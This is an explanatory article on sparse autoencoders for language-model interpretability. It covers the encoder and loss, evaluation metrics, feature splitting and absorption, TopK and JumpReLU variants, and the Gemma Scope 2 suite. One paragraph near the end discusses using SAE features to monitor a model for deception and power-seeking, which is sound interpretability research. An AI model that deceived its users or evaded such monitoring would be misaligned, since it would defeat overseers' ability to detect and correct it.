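# Sparse autoencoders for language models: decomposing activations into features, and working with many trained autoencoders

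## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In a language model, these activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing each word. For each list, the SAE gives a weight to a few directions and zero to the many thousands of others. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal parts of neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. It adapts an older technique, sparse dictionary learning, and became popular for language models in 2023. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as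 a valuable tool. Research groups now publish hundreds of trained SAEs for a single language model, so working with them involves choosing, labelling and testing as much as training.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses many units called neurons to transform each token's vector separately.

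*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector as a running sum, which it calls the residual stream. Each part of each layer reads the vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes a result, and adds it back. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

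An activation is the vector for one token at one such point, for example the residual stream after layer 12 or the outputs of the neurons in one MLP. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. There is little reason to expect each of its coordinates to have its own meaning, because no single coordinate has a special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the entire stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

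MLP neurons looked more promising, because each one passes through its own nonlinear function and so has a preferred axis, but many proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, and a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active. Researchers commonly saw neurons this way when SAEs were introduced, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since renewed the argument for interpreting them directly.

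### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis, which motivated SAEs, would explain why training produces such neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out at length. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and store more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts would then interfere with one another, because when one is present, the vector also points slightly along the directions of others. This interference stays low if each concept, such as Korean text or an HTTP request, appears in only a small share of tokens, so that few are present together.

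Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition can arise at all by training tiny networks on artificial data. A network was trained to compress a list of concept values into fewer numbers and then recover the list, using a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, at the output. One network had five concepts and two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, so the concepts interfered with one another. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two because it could not filter out this interference. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

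A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, each has its own correct next token, and a network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The team had been trying to train models whose neurons were monosemantic from the start. This reasoning, together with failed experiments, persuaded them to decompose the activations of ordinary models after training instead.

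### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis holds at some point in a model, an activation there is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a list longer than the number of dimensions. An SAE is a way of learning that list. Let the activation be $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $D$ numbers, and let the SAE have $F$ hidden units. Each hidden unit, together with its direction, is a feature. (Many papers say "latent", and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents.)

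The encoder works out how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned vector of $D$ weights, and the dot product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is large when the activation points in the same direction as $\mathbf{w}_i$. The learned number $b_i$ is added to the dot product. If $b_i$ is negative, the dot product must exceed $-b_i$ for the feature to be on. The activation function, ReLU, outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the feature is off. Later designs replace ReLU with other functions.

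The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing that the feature adds when it is active, and $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned offset, the same for every token. Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it is

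$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over a large collection of activations and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty: it adds up the strengths of all active features, and the number $\lambda$, which the researcher picks, sets its weight against the first term. A high $\lambda$ turns more features off and makes the copy worse, while a low one does the reverse.

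The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ prevents training from reducing the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the copy unchanged. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing every direction's length at one. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains, and the training uses no labels.

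An SAE's hidden layer is wider than its input, because superposition implies more concepts than dimensions, and $D$ directions would not be enough to represent them all. Most autoencoders have a narrower hidden layer because they are built to compress. With more directions than dimensions, an activation usually has infinitely many exact decompositions, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them to a few. Finding the sparsest one exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. An SAE's encoder instead approximates it with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. Bricken and colleagues thought this simplicity had an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might find directions that the language model cannot read. The SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

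### A two-dimensional example

Take an SAE with three features in two dimensions, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each has length one. The activation to explain is (1.2, 1.6), and the decoder's offset is zero. Several combinations rebuild it perfectly:

| Strengths on (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) | Active features | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
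| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0, 0, 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

They all have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the value in the last column, so the loss is lowest when only the diagonal feature is active.

The encoder has to learn to produce that answer. If each feature's encoder weights simply copied its decoder direction, with no threshold, the strengths would be 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All three features would fire, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice too large. With encoder weights of (1, −0.75), the horizontal feature has a strength of 0 on this activation and still has a strength of 1 on the activation (1, 0). The vector a feature uses for detection can therefore differ from the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

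The penalty also has the side effect of shrinking feature strengths. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a strength of 2.0 adds 0.40 to the loss, all of it from the penalty. A strength of 1.9 adds 0.38 in penalty and 0.01 in reconstruction error, for a total of 0.39, so training settles on 1.9. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as a reason for the newer designs.

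Suppose the language model uses (1, 0) for "plants" and (0, 1) for "legal text", and the activation comes from a forestry statute. The model has stored two concepts, and later layers may use them separately. The SAE represents them with a single feature, something like "forestry law", and its plants feature does not activate even though the text is about trees. This mistake doesn't show up in the loss, because the loss has no term for meaning or for what the model does next. SAEs trained on toy models do learn such combined features, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists whether this also happens in SAEs trained on real language models as an open problem.

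Sparsity is a stand-in for interpretability. A description with fewer parts is easier to read, and if concepts are sparse, the sparsity penalty pushes training in the right direction, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature will be interpretable. Templeton and colleagues call their training loss only a proxy for what they care about. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They tried a measure of total information, but it generally did not match their own judgement of which features made sense.

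### L0, variance unexplained and delta loss

In the absence of such a number, researchers report three modest ones.

L0 is the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means that the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from fewer features on average. The diagonal solution in the table above has an L0 of 1.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of a lazy rival that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

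$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0, and an SAE that does no better than always predicting the mean activation has an FVU of 1. Some papers give explained variance instead, which is one minus FVU.

Delta loss is the increase in a language model's cross-entropy loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on some text with the real activation, then again with the reconstruction, and subtracts the first loss from the second. Cross-entropy loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow, so a larger delta loss means the reconstruction does more damage to the model's predictions.

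FVU and delta loss can disagree because errors in an activation don't all affect later layers equally. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) measured both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. They suggest this is probably because later layers receive everything from earlier layers through the residual stream. A single MLP adds only a small part of the stream, so reconstructing that part badly does limited harm.

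All three numbers measure how compactly and faithfully an SAE reconstructs activations. An SAE full of forestry-law features could score well on all three, and McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of quality. Early arguments for SAEs therefore relied on people and other language models examining the features.

### The founding studies, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues published results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score features automatically, they had GPT-4 describe each feature from passages on which it fired, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. On samples of 150 per method, SAE features scored higher than single coordinates,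 random directions and the directions from two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in deeper layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and SAE features had hardly any advantage in the final layer. Scores also varied between features. The first five in one SAE's list scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

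The same paper has a test that does not depend on descriptions. The model is given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, and it should predict "Bob". The test is to copy feature strengths from a run in which Bob is called Vanessa, and count how many features must be copied before the predictions shift to match that run. It took fewer SAE features than PCA components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, sparser SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how closely the predictions could be made to match.

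In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed with a deeper study of a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and examined one with 4,096 features closely. One author scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron often seems to respond to a single concept if one inspects only its strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median score for features, taken over bands of activation strength, was 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The gap was wide, though the sample was small, with 412 bands from 162 features and neurons.

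Their best-known feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% among the feature's strongest activations and 25% among its weakest.

Two further results help show whether such features come from the model or only from the text. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions, and an SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The researchers also trained an SAE on a version of the language model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its features fired on one particular token, and most of the others made no sense to the researchers. This suggests that text statistics alone do not produce the richer features.

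Whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one was an open question until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's products. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of 0.35 or less. Randomly chosen features were again more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features that the team checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

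Larger SAEs also wasted more of their features. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired, compared with about 2% in the smallest. That left the largest with about 12 million working features. Even so, the team found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Rarity explains much of the gap. The team estimated that an SAE needs about a billion working features before it has one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction may still contain the information, because a few broader features can jointly pick out a rare concept, but a researcher who searches for a feature for one of the missing boroughs will not find it.

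### What researchers want from the features

With an SAE, unlike many other methods, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. The usual alternative, a probe, is a classifier trained on labelled examples of a concept the researcher has already chosen. An SAE learns its features first, and researchers work out afterwards what they represent. For instance, in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 features from a Google model and found that a large share were devoted to programming. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The feature seems to be a general signal for errors in code, and a researcher assembling labelled examples might well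 have chosen a narrower category.

Researchers also want to trace how a model reaches an answer. When a prompt has John say he wants to be alone and asks how he feels, Claude 3 Sonnet favours "sad". Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn (ablation) and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most influential features represented the wish to be alone and sadness. Ranking features by how strongly they fired was less informative because that list included a feature for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Such a trace explains only one prompt, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference between a model's weights as a central obstacle to moving from single examples to an account of the whole model.

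Finally, features can be used to change a model's behaviour. Adding a feature's direction to the activations, or holding its strength at a chosen value, is called steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they raised the code-error feature on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they set the feature far below zero on a program with a bug, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug.

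Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to catch a model deceiving its users by monitoring the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking but warned against overinterpreting them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so a feature that activates on the subject of lying is not evidence that the model itself is lying.

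## Why one language model ends up with hundreds of autoencoders

An SAE decomposes the activations at one point in one language model. Whoever trains it must also choose a width, an L0, an activation function and a training text, and trying several options for each multiplies the number of SAEs. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the release includes SAEs on all 34 layers, at 3 sites per layer, in 2 widths and at 2 levels of sparsity. These 34 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 408 SAEs are less than half of what the release contains for that model.

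### Layer and site

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, because the contents of the residual stream change from layer to layer. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that when Gemma 2 2B has to name a word's first letter, changing the residual stream at the word's own position has little effect after layer 17, because attention has already moved the information to the position where the model answers.

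Some layers are also harder to decompose than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues allowed 10 active features in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. The FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They used a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary SAEs. One way to save work is to group layers with similar activations and train one SAE per group, as Shu and colleagues describe in their survey.

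In each layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. An SAE on the attention outputs decomposes what attention has just brought in from other tokens, one on the MLP output decomposes what that MLP adds, and one on the residual stream decomposes everything accumulated so far. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream for finding features connected to a model's behaviour.

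### How the activation function controls sparsity

The early SAEs combined a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature strengths and controls L0 only indirectly. The researcher sets the penalty's weight but learns how many features are active only after training the SAE. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), an L0 of about 50 required a weight of 10 on Gemma 2 2B but only 0.5 on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

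Newer designs change the rule that decides which features are on. Let $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ be the encoder's output for feature $i$ before any activation function.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these numbers for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, though it usually includes an extra term to revive dead features, which have stopped firing. The drawback is that simple and complicated tokens get the same number of features.

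*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that limits tokens to an average of $k$ features each across a training batch. In a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest feature activations, so some tokens can use more features than others. After training, researchers replace this rule with a fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many training batches.

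JumpReLU has thresholds from the start, and learns a separate one, $\theta_i$, for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature that passes its threshold keeps its full strength. The loss then penalises the number of active features, written $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, instead of the sum of their strengths. This number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so it has no useful gradient, and training relies on an approximate one near the threshold. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues set a target $L^\star$ and penalised the squared distance from it:

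$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

They also penalised features for firing often, and found that this could eliminate every feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens.

A small example shows the difference between the rules. It has two tokens and four features, with $k$ at 2 and every JumpReLU threshold at 1:

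| Activation function | Token with z = 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, −1.0 | Token with z = 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 |
| TopK | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0 |

Because TopK keeps a fixed number of features per token, it keeps a weak one for the first token and drops a fairly strong one for the second.

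Studies disagree about which design is best. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but beats JumpReLU on delta loss only at $k = 16$. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because they considered it slightly better than the alternatives. Zhuo and colleagues found that TopK did better than JumpReLU. Their JumpReLU model stalled at 452 active features, above its target, with an FVU of 32.2% and 41.2% of its features dead. Their TopK model reached an FVU of 27.6% with 360 active features and 3.0% of its features dead.

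Their BatchTopK model did well in training, at 27.0%, but its figure rose to 29.0% once thresholds replaced the batch rule. The thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, because each feature's average left out batches in which it never fired. L0 then fell from 360 to 289. Anyone who loads a BatchTopK SAE may therefore get fewer active features than the number on its label.

### Width, feature splitting and feature absorption

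At a similar L0, a wider SAE reconstructs activations better. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs from the original Gemma Scope, each with slightly more than 40 active features per token. The one with 16,384 features has a mean squared error of 1.72, and the one with 32,768 has 1.59. But when an SAE's width doubles, only about a third of the features in the larger SAE represent new concepts, according to earlier work cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

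Many of the other features come from feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a single feature for punctuation marks. Each new feature is easy to interpret, but the SAE no longer has a feature for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that concept.

Chanin and colleagues studied splitting with a task whose answers are easy to check, naming the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B some words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a probe on these activations and looked for the Gemma Scope feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. In one SAE on the model's first layer, the letter L had two features, one for words starting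 with a lowercase l and one for words starting with a capital. They don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to find.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which represents the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, which confirms that feature 1085 was representing the first letter in place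 of feature 6510.

Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length one at right angles. With a separate feature for each, the SAE needs two active features to represent "short". If the direction of the "short" feature is instead the sum of both, that feature alone is enough. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the number of active features falls from 2 to 1, and an L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$.

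Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

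A researcher who reads only the examples on which feature 6510 fires won't discover the gaps, because all of those examples do start with S. The gaps matter most to someone who needs to catch every case of something, such as biased or deceptive behaviour. No SAE in the study had first-letter features that matched the probes on F1, a score that counts both false alarms and misses.

### Matryoshka training

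Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, is meant to keep general features intact as an SAE gets wider. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and require shorter lists of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of list lengths, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

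where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the term that revives dead features, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

Suppose "starts with S" is feature 50 and "short" is feature 9,000. When the SAE has to reconstruct the word "short" from its first 1,000 features, it can't use feature 9,000. If feature 50 stayed off, this reconstruction would lack the S direction and its loss would rise, so training favors keeping feature 50 on. On artificial data with a known hierarchy of concepts, the general features of a Matryoshka SAE kept firing alongside the specific ones, while those of an ordinary SAE did not.

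Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs. They also take longer to train. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 1.25 times as long per step. Bussmann and colleagues hoped that a single SAE with both broad and narrow features would spare researchers from training many widths. So far the method has not replaced the large suites. McDougall and colleagues used a version of it for Gemma Scope 2 and still released several widths. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or L0 values.

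### What happens when L0 is wrong

A higher L0 improves reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B and found an FVU of 0.226 at an L0 of 38 and 0.186 at an L0 of 76. Researchers have usually treated this as a trade-off in which any reasonably low L0 is acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction changed smoothly as they varied the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

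*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 does have a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong features because it can reduce its loss by mixing concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has (0, 1). A appears alone on 40% of tokens, B appears alone on 20%, and both appear on the other 40%. The SAE can use only one feature per token. If its two features have exactly the right directions, it reconstructs every single-concept token perfectly but misses one concept whenever both appear, for an average squared error of 0.40. Tilting the first feature's direction to (0.8, 0.6) raises the error on tokens with A alone from 0 to 0.36, but lowers the error on tokens with both concepts from 1 to 0.04. The average error falls to 0.16, so training favors a feature that mixes A with B.

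Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE with the correct features, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from them. One concept was correlated with each of the other four, and the features for those four came to include some of its direction, or some of the opposite direction when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a feature for French poetry could similarly include a little of the direction opposite to Harry Potter.

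With 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who judged by reconstruction would therefore have discarded the correct SAE. Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts but left many features intact, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. Lowering L0 to the right value during training worked well, but raising it from too low a value left many features wrong.

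Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. A wrong L0 should make features mix concepts, and features that mix the same concepts have similar decoder directions, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should rise. On SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average jumped once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of features can classify text, also worked best around 200. The two results agree, but they come from a few layers of two small models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out values that are far too low, because in one Gemma layer it hardly changed over a wide range of L0.

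Most public SAEs have a lower L0 than that. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that cover every layer have target L0s of 10 and 100, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 30 to 60 for most people. These values may still be suitable, since the best L0 depends on the SAE's width and may differ between language models. It also seems to depend on the concept. In the first-letter study, the cleanest features came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. A suite with several L0 values at least lets a researcher check whether a finding holds at more than one of them.

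### Training text, chat models and seeds

An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a concept that rarely appears in its training text. Wider SAEs also need more text. Shu and colleagues note that the original Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. For specialised subjects, they describe a method that uses search tools to collect relevant text, so that rare concepts appear more often in the training data.

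A language model often comes in two versions. The base model has learned only to continue text, and the chat or instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. For each base-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made a chat version by continuing to train the base SAE on the chat model's answers to real users' prompts. Most features persist through this training, so a researcher can compare the feature with the same number in both SAEs.

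Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with extra seeds for some settings, so researchers can check whether a feature appears with more than one seed.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Suites often also include related models such as transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but its loss is $\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2$, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the MLP's real output and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the transcoder's prediction. An SAE on the MLP output describes only that output, while a transcoder also describes which inputs led to it. This helps researchers trace how a model reaches an answer, because the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear once the attention patterns are held fixed. Some transcoders add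 a skip connection, a single matrix that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation so that the features don't have to. This improved reconstruction in Gemma Scope 2.

A crosscoder learns a single set of features for several sets of activations. The activations can come from different layers, in which case a concept that persists through the model can have one feature instead of one per layer. They can also come from different models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare snapshots of a language model from different stages of training.

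A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a model with 36 layers, this takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders would need only 36. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### The full count and what it costs

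The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 lists every combination of settings. For the 4B base model, they add up as follows:

| Part of the suite | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on every layer | 34 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths × 2 L0 targets | 408 |
| Residual-stream SAEs on four layers | 4 layers × 4 widths × 3 L0 targets | 48 |
| Attention and MLP SAEs on four layers | 4 layers × 2 sites × 3 widths × 3 L0 targets | 72 |
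| Transcoders on every layer | 34 layers × 2 widths × 2 L0 targets × 2 (with and without skip connection) | 272 |
| Transcoders on four layers | 4 layers × 3 widths × 3 L0 targets × 2 | 72 |
| Crosscoders | 4 widths × 2 L0 targets | 8 |
| Total | | 880 |

The chat versions double this to 1,760, not counting any extra seeds. The true number may be slightly lower, because 40 of the combinations for each version appear in both an all-layer row and a four-layer row, and the two entries may be the same model. Widths range from about 16,000 features to a million, and only the residual-stream SAEs and the crosscoders reach a million.

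For the whole Gemma 3 family, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Training one SAE takes much less compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training on 1.5 billion tokens takes about 12 hours on a single H100, a GPU common in data centres, and training on 300 million takes about 3 hours. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports 20 hours on the older A100 to train an SAE with 24,576 features on a billion tokens for the small model GPT-2. At 12 hours each, the 408 SAEs would take one H100 about 200 days, but the original Gemma Scope used several times more text per SAE.

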